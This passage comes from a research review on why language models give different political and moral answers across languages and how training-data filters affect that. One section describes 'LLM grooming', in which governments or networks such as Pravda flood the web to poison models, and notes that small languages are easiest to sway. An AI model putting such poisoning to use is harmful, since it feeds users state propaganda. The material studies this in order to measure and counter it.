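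The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the local language was more favourable than the one in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the local one was slightly more critical. The researchers suggest that competing news outlets may produce more negative coverage. The pattern largely held when they compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It appeared for questions about the country itself, but not for questions about the United States and China.

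Press freedom correlates with many other factors, including wealth, the amount of text online and what citizens dare to write. A ranking of 37 countries can't separate the effect of state media from these, and the study did not measure how much state media text each language's training data contained. WorldStateMedia now makes it possible to measure this for many of the languages. If state media is the cause, the gap should track the amount of state media text about politics more closely than it tracks the press freedom score.

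A smaller study in the paper's supplement suggests that the mechanism extends beyond propaganda. Waight and colleagues asked models about the vaccination schedules of more than 59 countries. They conclude that what public health authorities publish can also influence answers, and that this influence depends on how exclusively one country uses the language. Vaccination schedules are a useful comparison because they involve little national pride.

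The pattern persists in newer models. Good Authority shows it for GPT-5.5 in the 37 countries and China. *Cross-National Audit* covers eight more models and also excludes questions the models refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so comparisons between the two are unreliable.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media control best explains them together. There is strong evidence that the training data contains government text and that such text can change a model's answers. It is still unclear how much of the gap in commercial models this text explains. Asking a base model and its finished version the same paired questions would help answer that.

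### Flooding the web on purpose

Waight and colleagues think that the influence so far has been mostly unintentional, a by-product of governments' efforts to persuade their own citizens. But a government could also publish text to influence models deliberately, a tactic usually called "LLM grooming". Many researchers suspect the Pravda network of doing this. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages but attract few human readers, which led the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, to suggest that the sites are really meant for crawlers and language models.

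In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some cited the network's articles as sources. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Only 5% of the chatbot answers in their audit repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly with a warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. They attribute these cases to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable text. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim finds the network's version because hardly anyone else has written about it.

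The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement. NewsGuard started from claims that the network had promoted, and some of its prompts were leading or openly malicious, so its test measures what a determined user can obtain. Neither test provides much evidence about pretraining, because a chatbot that cites a web page has usually just found it through a search.

Retrieval can have a large effect by itself. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied them with state media articles to consult. The researchers took Wikipedia's answer as the reference and measured how far agreement with it depended on the language of the question:

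relative gap = (C − N) / N

When the models saw only English articles from the outlets of the country whose language they were answering in, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R's agreement with Wikipedia was more than twice as high in the language of the country that controls the territory as the average in the other claimants' languages. When the models saw articles from all the claimants, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia.

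This supports the data void explanation, since the models followed one government most closely when they had no competing account. It also suggests that flooding would work best in languages with little text. A few thousand pages would make little difference among the 636 million in Chinese, but they could change the balance in Uyghur or Turkmen, whether a model learns from them or finds them in a search. Independent publishers who block crawlers to protect their work may unintentionally enlarge such voids.

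### Left and right in open training data

Governments are only one source of political slant. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training data of the open model families Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and had two language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When the two disagreed, they used one model's label.

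| Dataset | Stage | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

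Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, but the exact ratios are uncertain because at least 93% of each dataset was neutral. If the labelling models wrongly labelled just 2% of neutral pages as political, those errors would make up about a third of the 6% of Dolma 3 that they labelled political. The check on web documents could not measure this kind of error because it used 81 left-leaning texts, 64 right-leaning texts and no neutral ones. In a separate check on news articles, the models missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, which would make the real imbalance larger than measured.

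Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the data with the models' answers on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. The correlation was 0.88, and most base models already showed it. This suggests that post-training is not the only source of the lean, even though the post-training data were more lopsided.

However, the correlation is across issues, and the pretraining collections contain very similar positions, so the comparison can't show that training a model on more right-wing text would move it to the right. Weeber and colleagues' training on party manifestos is better evidence that changing the text changes a model's opinions. Ceron and colleagues also removed all non-English documents, so their ratios may help explain why models lean left in English, but not why some score further left in French.

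## Measuring moral judgments and values across languages

Many questions people ask chatbots involve values but not politics, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake or how much to give up for an ageing parent. Researchers test models on such questions using moral dilemmas, surveys written for people, and short scenarios scored on value scales.

*Same Values, Different Languages* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses dilemmas to measure a model's values. In one, the model governs a mountainous county where new resorts would bring growth but could damage wildlife habitats, and environmental groups want a complete ban on building. One option is to go ahead with the resorts in the name of the county's freedom to choose its own path. The model rates how closely this matches what it would choose, from 0 (completely unlike its choice) to 4 (very much like it). Mistral-7B rated this option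 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

In the World Values Survey, people in dozens of countries rate how far divorce can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers can put the same question to a model and compare its answer with those of real populations. But questionnaires built for people may not work on models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a test of 56 models on 29 questionnaires. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, so their answers to the two kinds of item had a correlation of −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, the correlation was +0.61 to +0.81, which means that they tended to agree with both.

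Didenko and colleagues use short scenarios in which the model must recommend one of two acceptable options. In an invented example, a woman's parents want her to take over the family shop, but she wants to study abroad. Studying abroad would count as the "emancipative" choice and taking over the shop as the "obedient" one. The model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the emancipative option.

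### Skill at judging values

Some tests measure how well a model judges the values in other people's text, rather than what the model itself would choose. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,750 questions with answers, in 14 languages, and asked whether the values in each answer were appropriate. Native speakers had already labelled the answers. A model's accuracy is the share of these labels it matches, so a model could score well and still give one-sided advice.

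GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 83.1% in Spanish to 56.7% in Chinese, a gap of 26 points. When Chen and colleagues added a checklist based on the labelling rules, the gap between the model's best and worst languages fell to 15 points. Chinese became its best language, at 79.1%, and Spanish dropped to 68.3%.

The mix of answers in each language could cause such a reversal. Without the checklist, GPT-5.2 was lenient. It correctly labelled 92.3% of the appropriate answers but only 57.5% of the inappropriate ones. With the checklist it was strict, and the figures were 36.9% and 94.9%. If q is the share of inappropriate answers in a language and the model is equally skilled in all of them, then

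accuracy without checklist = 92.3% × (1 − q) + 57.5% × q

accuracy with checklist = 36.9% × (1 − q) + 94.9% × q

In a language where half the answers are inappropriate, the model would score 74.9% without the checklist and 65.9% with it. In a language where 80% are inappropriate, it would score 64.5% without the checklist and 83.3% with it. The model would therefore seem ten points worse in the second language without the checklist and 17 points better with it, although its skill was the same in both languages.

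Chen and colleagues also collected the questions separately in each language, so some sets may be harder than others. They think the gaps probably come from differences in training data, but they did not test this. Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller gap of about 11 points, with or without the checklist, and part of that is noise because each language has only about 340 answers.

### Changing verdicts, similar reasons

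Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, measured both skill and expressed values. They asked 13 open models for moral verdicts and reasons in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They scored the verdicts against human ones using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

Farid and colleagues' most important dataset is UniMoral, for which speakers of each language supplied both the dilemmas and the verdicts. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They conclude that translation errors and English-speaking labellers can't be the main reason the models score highest in English. But the dilemmas also differ between languages, and some sets may be more contested than others.

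The Hindi score looks too low to come from moral disagreement alone. A model that gives the same answer to every two-way choice in an evenly split set gets an F1 of 2/3 for that answer and 0 for the other, an average of 0.33. Some models may therefore have failed at the task in Hindi, for example by repeating one answer. On a dataset with Chinese scenarios and labels, Russian scored highest, at 0.51. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the order of the languages on that dataset means little.

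The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had an LLM judge identify the ethical theories in the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, their most accurate model. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by its effects on well-being, made up 38% to 56% of the total in five languages. In Hindi, reasoning from duties and rules was the most common, at 38%. Appeals to divine command made up at most 3% in any language, including Arabic.

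The prompts probably account for some of this similarity. The prompts for part of the material name the theory to apply, and one tells the model to act as an expert in utilitarian ethics. An expert also checked only 40 of the judge's labels, all for English or Hindi explanations.

To see whether the shifts follow speakers' values, Farid and colleagues used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas had filled in a questionnaire on these concerns, and the researchers tested whether their answers predicted the models' choices for each of the 30 combinations of language and concern. They report four significant links, where chance would produce one or two. Two were in Russian, one was in English and one was in Spanish, with none in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With only 194 dilemmas per language,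 the test could easily have missed moderate links, so it is weak evidence for or against a match between the models' choices and speakers' values.

In the translated scenarios, words about loyalty were associated with more permissive verdicts from the models in Hindi, as were words about authority in Arabic and Spanish. Farid and colleagues think the Hindi result partly fits the community-oriented values that other researchers report in South Asia. But they identified these words with a dictionary translated from English, which may not capture how Hindi speakers talk about loyalty.

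### Nearly the same scores in English and Russian

Didenko and colleagues, who measure only expressed values, found much more stability. Their 224 scenarios cover two scales derived from the World Values Survey, one from obedient to emancipative and the other from sacred to secular, both scored from 0 to 1. Eleven models answered the scenarios in English and in a Russian translation. The average change between languages was 0.029 on the first scale and 0.036 on the second, and no model's change remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The model's role affected scores far more than the language did. Across all 20 models in the study, the average English score was 0.57 when the model acted for someone and 0.80 when it judged another person's behaviour.

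The study was too small to rule out modest effects. By its own estimate, detecting a change of 0.03 takes about 1,000 scenarios, and each scale had 112. Ten of the eleven models scored as more emancipative in Russian, which suggests either a small real shift or a slight bias in the translation.

The models may also look more consistent than they are. The order of the options never changed, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that a program could classify. A model that tends to pick the second option would get a similar score in any language. A pilot study found no large effect of order, but its records don't show which models or how many scenarios it used.

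A stable score can also hide many changed answers. A change of 0.036 is a net change of four answers out of 112, whether a model switches only four answers or switches 14 one way and 10 the other. The findings of Farid and colleagues and of Didenko and colleagues may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

The format of the questions also matters. In a 2025 study with five languages, Didenko's group found that changing the language often affected answers more than changing the model did. The study used brief attitude questions, and the group thinks the lack of context made the models more sensitive to language. The choice of models could also affect the results. In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, which tested three older models in six languages, GPT-4 was the most consistent, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 varied significantly across languages.

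### Chinese social values and debate statements

Xu and colleagues measured how much four open models support 12 "Chinese Social Values", such as patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. These are the same as the "core socialist values" that the Communist Party promotes, and the topics of the test's dilemmas come from the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. The test therefore measures support for an official ideal, which may differ from what Chinese speakers believe. The table shows average support out of 100 in four of the six languages.

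| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Support isn't highest in the Chinese column for any of the models, though it should be if they adapted to Chinese culture when answering in Chinese. Mistral's support is by far the lowest there.

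The rating task shows the model only one of the two options. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between both, it picked the one in line with the official value with a probability of about 62% in all four languages, so its gap between Chinese and English disappeared. A low rating can also reflect another value on the same list. Mistral's Chinese answer to the resort dilemma, which put wildlife before growth, counted against "freedom", but it may reflect "harmony", which Xu and colleagues define as including harmony with nature.

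Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, also measured expressed values. They took statements from Kialo, a debate website, and scored them on six scales of national culture devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. For instance, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory scores −2 on individualism. GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5 responded to the statements in English and Chinese, and the language made no significant difference for most scales and models. The same four models produced the scores for the statements, though human reviewers accepted about 95% of the labels they checked for relevance. No Chinese speaker checked the translations.

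### Should values be the same in every language?

Negru and colleagues find this uniformity worrying because people from different cultures get answers based on assumptions they may not share. Didenko and colleagues also describe it as a serious fault when a model is fluent in a language but follows foreign norms, for example in hiring or customer service. On this view, someone who asks in Hindi about caring for their parents should get advice that takes family duty seriously.

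The case for uniform values rests on equal treatment and predictability. A bilingual person who asks about leaving a marriage should not get stricter advice in Arabic than in English. A developer can also test and explain one set of values more easily than fifty.

Much of the dispute depends on how well language indicates culture. Arabic speakers live in more than 20 countries, and many people who write to a model in English grew up with another language. Farid and colleagues warn against treating language as a direct proxy for culture. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues caution that people might form stereotypes of other cultures from a model's output. A model could instead adapt to what people say about their own situation, whichever language they use.

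Adaptation also raises the question of whose values count. Chen and colleagues point out that people may treat LGBT issues as a matter of individual rights in the United States and as a violation of traditional morality in many Arab countries. A model that followed the majority view when answering in Arabic would fail a gay Arabic speaker, who may have few people to ask.

Chen and colleagues' labelling rules offer a compromise. Answers should keep to the accepted position on issues with settled law, science or ethics, and should cover the main views and respect local laws and sensitivities on disputed ones. Someone must still decide which issues are settled. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 500 answers while playing people from ten countries, agreement was below 90% for every pair of countries and below 70% for some.

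### Telling adaptation from error

Whatever one thinks of adaptation, a shift counts as adaptation only if it moves towards what speakers of the language say in surveys. Let m(E) and m(A) be a model's answers to the same survey question in English and Arabic, and s the average answer of Arabic-speaking respondents. Then

gain = |m(E) − s| − |m(A) − s|

A positive gain means the model came closer to the respondents when it answered in Arabic. Suppose the respondents average 3 on the ten-point divorce question. If a model answers 8 in English and 5 in Arabic, its distance from that average falls from 5 to 2, a gain of 3. If it answers 10 in Arabic instead, the distance rises from 5 to 7, so the gain is −2 and the shift is an error by this standard.

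A positive gain can mislead, because if a model understands little Arabic and answers at random, its answers would average 5.5, which is also closer to 3 than 8 is. The test therefore needs the same comprehension check as political questions, and a second population for comparison. Answers in Arabic should move towards Egyptian respondents' answers more than towards American respondents' answers. Averages also hide disagreement among speakers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale avoid this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* by comparing the whole distribution of a model's answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with World Values Survey data.

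In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues compared models' answers with surveys from Egypt and the United States. GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat, a model built for Arabic, matched each country better when prompted in its main language. Llama 2's chat version matched both countries better in English, while mT0-XXL was closer to Egyptians in English and to Americans in Arabic.

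*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested language models with the Moral Machine, an experiment that asks whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. The models' preferences varied with the language and differed from people's, sometimes strongly.

The 2026 studies did not include the full test, but we can check the direction of some shifts. The table lists the four significant differences that Negru and colleagues highlight, on a scale from −2 to 2. The last column compares the direction of each shift with the difference between China and the United States in Hofstede's national scores.

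| Model and scale | English | Chinese | China, compared with the US | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | −0.41 | Lower | Away |
| GPT-4.1, long-term orientation | 0.18 | 0.64 | Higher | Towards |
| DeepSeek R1, power distance | −0.22 | −0.43 | Higher | Away |
| DeepSeek R1, long-term orientation | 1.09 | 1.00 | Higher | Away |

Only one of the four shifts is towards China's position, and it involves a scale with just 24 relevant statements. The small shift towards emancipative values that Didenko and colleagues found in Russian is also the opposite of what adaptation would produce, because Russians score lower on these values than people in most English-speaking countries. The cases are few, but they look more like error or noise than adaptation.

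### What ties the shifts to training text

Hämmerl and colleagues provide early evidence that values can differ between languages in models without safety training. The older multilingual models they tested showed different moral biases in different languages, and these differences did not necessarily match those between human respondents in different countries. Pretraining is the most likely source of these biases, but the study did not test this by changing the pretraining text.

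AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models with different mixes of languages in their training data. They attribute Llama 2's better results in English to its mostly English pretraining. AceGPT is a useful comparison because its developers continued Llama 2's pretraining on Arabic text. It matched Egyptian respondents better in Arabic, as one would expect if models learn Arabic speakers' values from Arabic text. However, the developers also post-trained it in Arabic, which could have had the same effect.

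The backward result for mT0-XXL is a reason not to assume that a more even mix of languages is enough. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) suggests that the model suffered from the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model must divide limited capacity among many languages. mT0-XXL also descends from a model trained on mC4, where the 2021 audit found so much noise in small languages. But Arabic is not a small language, and mT0-XXL differs from the other models in too many ways to attribute the result to that noise.

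*Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2024) reports that pretraining on more diverse data makes one culture less dominant in a model's answers, including those about values and opinions. This finding is evidence about the sources of the pretraining text but doesn't address the text's quality.

Farid and colleagues looked for a more direct link by searching OLMo-2-32B's public training data for phrases from the model's answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers belonged to matching passages, and the share was similarly low in other languages. Most matching pages were in the same language as the answer, for example 97% for English and 89% for Chinese. The researchers conclude that the model generalises from varied sources more than it copies, but say the matches don't show which documents caused a judgment.

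The search also can't detect influence between languages. A Chinese phrase matches only text containing that phrase, so the search would miss an attitude the model learned from English pages and expressed in Chinese.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters most. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that pretrained models already represent all five moral foundations and that post-training changes these representations. Negru and colleagues think post-training is the more plausible source of the values they measured, mainly because they doubt that developers deliberately slant web text. But web text can be one-sided before any developer collects it. Didenko and colleagues write that the pretraining mix does not predict shifts between languages, since models trained mostly on Russian text did not shift significantly. But no model in their study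 shifted significantly after correction, so the result provides little evidence either way.

The AI company Cohere (2026) has begun to measure how much cultural content there is in the data used at each stage of training. It tagged samples from popular pretraining, fine-tuning, alignment and reasoning datasets, and describes a "culture funnel" that it links partly to what post-training datasets contain and how developers curate them.

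None of these studies varied the quality of pretraining text while holding its language, amount and sources fixed. *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness* comes closest, relating properties such as coherence and variety of vocabulary in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets to how well models perform on cultural tests after training on each dataset. But it uses fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data, and cultural performance is not the same as moral judgment.

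The experiment proposed earlier for refusals, with clean, noisy and single-source text, could fill the gap if researchers also gave each model the survey test. Noise would probably make answers less stable and move them towards the middle of the scale, while single-source text should move them towards the views of its publishers.

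## Choosing filters for each language and checking their effect

Developers choose their training text long before anyone knows exactly how it will affect a model's values. Most of the filters they use were first developed for English. For every other language, they must decide whether to block words, score pages for toxicity or quality, ban sources, remove topics, or repeat the remaining text. Any of these steps can change what a model learns about people and politics.

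### Word blocklists

The simplest filter deletes every page that contains a forbidden word. The best-documented case is C4, an English corpus built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its makers used a public list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the list. The filter removed 7.6% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were about three times as long as the rest, presumably because a longer text is more likely to contain a listed word.

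They grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of any other identity they checked. They also read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most were offensive or sexual, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not, and several of these discussed same-sex relationships and marriage.

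The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets labeled the dialects, so it may have mislabeled many web pages, but the gap is very large. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that newer open corpora still underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language.

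Writing a blocklist requires speakers who know the language's slang, its harmless double meanings and the endings its words can take. The English list includes "sex", which is also the Swedish word for six, so the C4 rule would delete any Swedish page that spells out that number. Finnish nouns have dozens of forms, so a translated list that contains only dictionary forms would miss most of them. If a language has no list, the filter removes nothing. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists even in English.

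### Toxicity classifiers

A classifier can take a word's context into account, but it needs labelled examples. According to *Apertus*, the Swiss model's developers trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. They used them to score web documents in each language and dropped the highest-scoring 5%.

Most of the examples came from ToxicCommons, a dataset of scanned books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024). Llama 3.1 labelled the text using instructions that the researchers had refined against only 15 human-annotated passages. It was very sensitive to any description of violence, and Apertus's developers counted every score above zero as toxic. Their classifiers may therefore give high scores to ordinary war reporting. *Toxicity of the Commons*, the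 paper that describes the dataset, also warns that toxicity classifiers do poorly on text unlike their training data, and modern web pages are very unlike 19th-century newspapers.

ToxicCommons covers eight of the nine languages, so the developers probably chose languages that had labels available. The exception is Chinese, for which they used comments labelled for sexuality-related toxicity. A classifier trained on those comments would learn little about ethnic hatred, for example. The corpus has 1,811 languages, and the developers applied no toxicity or quality filters outside the 20 with the most text.

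Dropping the same share of documents from every language also affects the languages very differently. Suppose two languages have a million documents each, and the classifier ranks every toxic document above every harmless one.

| | 1% toxic | 15% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic documents before filtering | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| Documents dropped | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless documents dropped | 40,000 | 0 |
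| Toxic documents left | 0 | 100,000 |

These are the best possible results, so a real filter would drop at least 40,000 harmless documents in the first language and leave at least 100,000 toxic ones in the second, where more than a tenth of the remaining text would be toxic. If only 80% of the toxic documents in the first language reached the top 5%, the filter would remove 8,000 toxic documents and 42,000 harmless ones.

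A fixed share is convenient because scores from separately trained classifiers are not comparable, so a score of 0.8 may mean different things in Polish and Chinese. Developers could instead have native speakers label a few hundred documents from several score ranges in each language, then set the cut-off where, for example, fewer than half the documents are really toxic.

### How often people agree with the filters

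In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention someone's gender or regional origin. Two were word lists, including the one used to filter C4, and two were classifiers. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. One classifier had flagged a sentence about examining a wart by scraping off a little rough skin.

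This doesn't mean that filters are wrong 88.5% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the students agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.46). The students also judged single sentences, while a filter for training data usually removes whole documents. But even a much lower figure would mean that these filters discard a lot of text that people find acceptable.

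Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. These rates don't measure how much of all text about each group the list would remove.

The filters also missed harmful text. All four passed 2,948 sentences that a guardrail, a program that screens a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs, marked as toxic or demeaning.

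The audit covers only English, and Stranisci and colleagues leave other languages to future work. The earlier *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English models, tested the filters described in them, and found that removing harmful text also left vulnerable groups less represented in the data. Filters in other languages probably have similar faults, but nobody can infer from the English results which groups those filters affect.

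### Quality rules and quality classifiers

The older quality filters use numerical rules, such as a limit on how much of a page can be repeated text. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues compared five ways of setting these limits for each language, including keeping the English values. They trained 207 trial models, each on 29 billion tokens, across nine languages.

No single method was best for every rule. For the rules on repetition, they chose to keep the limit at the same relative distance from the average as in English:

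limit = mean + σ × (English limit − English mean) / English σ

The unlabeled mean and standard deviation (σ) are those of the new language. If the English limit is two standard deviations above the English mean, the Finnish limit is two Finnish standard deviations above the Finnish mean. For another group of rules, the limit is the value that would remove exactly 10% of the language's Wikipedia.

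They also tested the language classifier's cut-off, whose formula appears at the start. Models for Arabic and Russian did best with cut-offs above 0.8. Models for Swahili did best with a cut-off of about 0.3, which discarded almost 65% of the Swahili pages. A uniform cut-off of 0.7, as in mC4, would have discarded more of them.

Models trained on FineWeb2 outperformed those trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages, though a corpus designed by specialists did better still in some languages. The tests measured reading comprehension, general knowledge and reasoning, but not bias.

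These methods need a sample of normal writing. Where a language has no Wikipedia, Penedo and colleagues used the language classifier's training texts, which for many small languages are mostly Bible translations. Rules based on scripture may reject a chat between friends as defective. Assumptions drawn from English can cause similar errors in widely spoken languages. Informal Arabic, for example, often omits punctuation at the ends of lines, so *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) accepts Arabic pages without it. A rule that required it would favour edited text over ordinary people's posts, and so might change which opinions appear in the training data.

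Newer filters are trained on examples of good text. Apertus used them in 20 languages, keeping the best-scoring third of documents at first and only the best tenth in a later stage of pretraining. It did not filter FineWeb2's text in other languages any further. A German page therefore had to look structured and informative to be included, while a Hausa page only had to pass the basic rules. This difference could itself make a model's German and Hausa answers less alike.

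*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that existing filtering methods either need good text in the language to learn from or remain untested beyond high-resource languages. One solution is to train a single classifier on many languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) found that such a classifier did at least as well as separate ones in low-resource languages, judging by a one-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text. But it may also apply the larger languages' standards of good writing to the smaller ones, and accuracy scores would not reveal that.

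Strict quality filters may not be worthwhile. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. The strictest kept only 2.1% of the text. The filters helped a model with 15 million parameters, but for models with at least 330 million, the unfiltered text gave the best results if training went on long enough. This held even though the models were tested on predicting English text and more than 70% of the unfiltered text had failed the English filter. Large models also benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

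This finding suggests that the results of testing filters on small models may reverse in larger ones. It also supports using loose filters in small languages, where developers have the least text to spare. Mohri and colleagues say that false content could still do harm if it looks just like good content. They found little of it in Common Crawl, but the government-scripted news discussed earlier comes close to that description.

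### Lists of sources

Removing known propaganda outlets requires someone who knows who runs each site. For TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues relied on public and custom lists of banned domains, including outlets under EU sanctions and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. They describe this step as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. The sanctions prohibit broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, but it is not obvious that they also forbid training a model on it.

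Lists of state media outlets exist for Russian partly because European governments have spent years studying Russian media. For a language whose media no regulator monitors, a developer may have to start from a general database such as State Media Monitor and ask local journalists to check it, because without a list the outlets stay in the pretraining data.

Domain lists also go out of date quickly. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found only 37 articles from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl in November 2024, and roughly 40,000 in English alone a year later. Domain lists can't catch official wording that appears on other sites, and Waight and colleagues found that most official wording in Chinese appears on such sites.

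Honoring publishers' refusals to be crawled can also create an imbalance. Apertus's developers checked which sites had barred AI crawlers by January 2025 and removed those sites' text from every year back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. Judging by the WorldStateMedia figures, independent news sites seem more likely than state media to bar crawlers. If so, applying current refusals to old text removes more independent reporting than state reporting. Developers should still honor the refusals, but they could license some independent news in the affected languages to make up for the loss.

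### Removing topics

After removing the banned domains, Bergmanis and colleagues still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in their Russian text. They sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters with a topic model, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. Then they deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before when training a language model.

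The developers argue that Russian law had already distorted the text. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has carried sentences of up to 15 years, and an expansion of the "LGBT propaganda" law in December 2022 effectively criminalised dissent from the state's position. Russian pages on these topics therefore tend to express one view, while writers in the corpus's other languages can disagree in public. Leaving the text in would have passed the result of censorship on to the model.

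One objection to filtering is that deleting a subject from one language's data is itself a political choice. In *The LLM data dilemma*, a post on its blog, Tilde acknowledges that its team often had to make "judgment calls" about acceptable content. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that the techniques developers use to make models safe also suit censors. They cite, for example, reports that Chinese AI companies use keywords to filter training data for material that violates "core socialist values". They consider filtering before training the most thorough method, since a model can't reproduce information that was missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later.

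Ball and Hackemann reserve "misuse" for controls that violate human rights or serve a few powerful people at everyone else's expense. They don't discuss TildeOpen, and filtering out war propaganda doesn't clearly do either. But Bergmanis and colleagues' method has weaknesses. A topic model groups texts by subject, not opinion, so the same step also deletes an exiled journalist's criticism of the war, a support page for gay teenagers and a history of the Gulag. The collections they used include text from well before 2022, when the wartime law did not yet exist. They acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums.

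The contrast with other languages is also less clear than TildeOpen's developers suggest. Their corpus includes Serbian, and state-controlled outlets supply a much larger share of Serbian pages in Latin script than of Russian pages. Serbian also has independent media, so the two cases are not equivalent, but the developers don't explain how restricted a country's press must be before its language gets this treatment.

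A filter would be easier to defend if it removed text based on the position it takes and its source, and kept Russian-language writing by the war's opponents. Such a filter requires labelled examples and Russian speakers from different backgrounds to check them. If a developer has neither, leaving the text in and adding independent reporting seems safer than deleting whole subjects.

Bergmanis and colleagues ran no bias or safety tests, so it is unknown whether the deletion changed any of the model's answers. They say that many of their languages have no suitable tests, and that translated American tests would measure the wrong stereotypes. But Chupilkin's 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, which exist in 112 languages, would have been a reasonable start for testing this filter.

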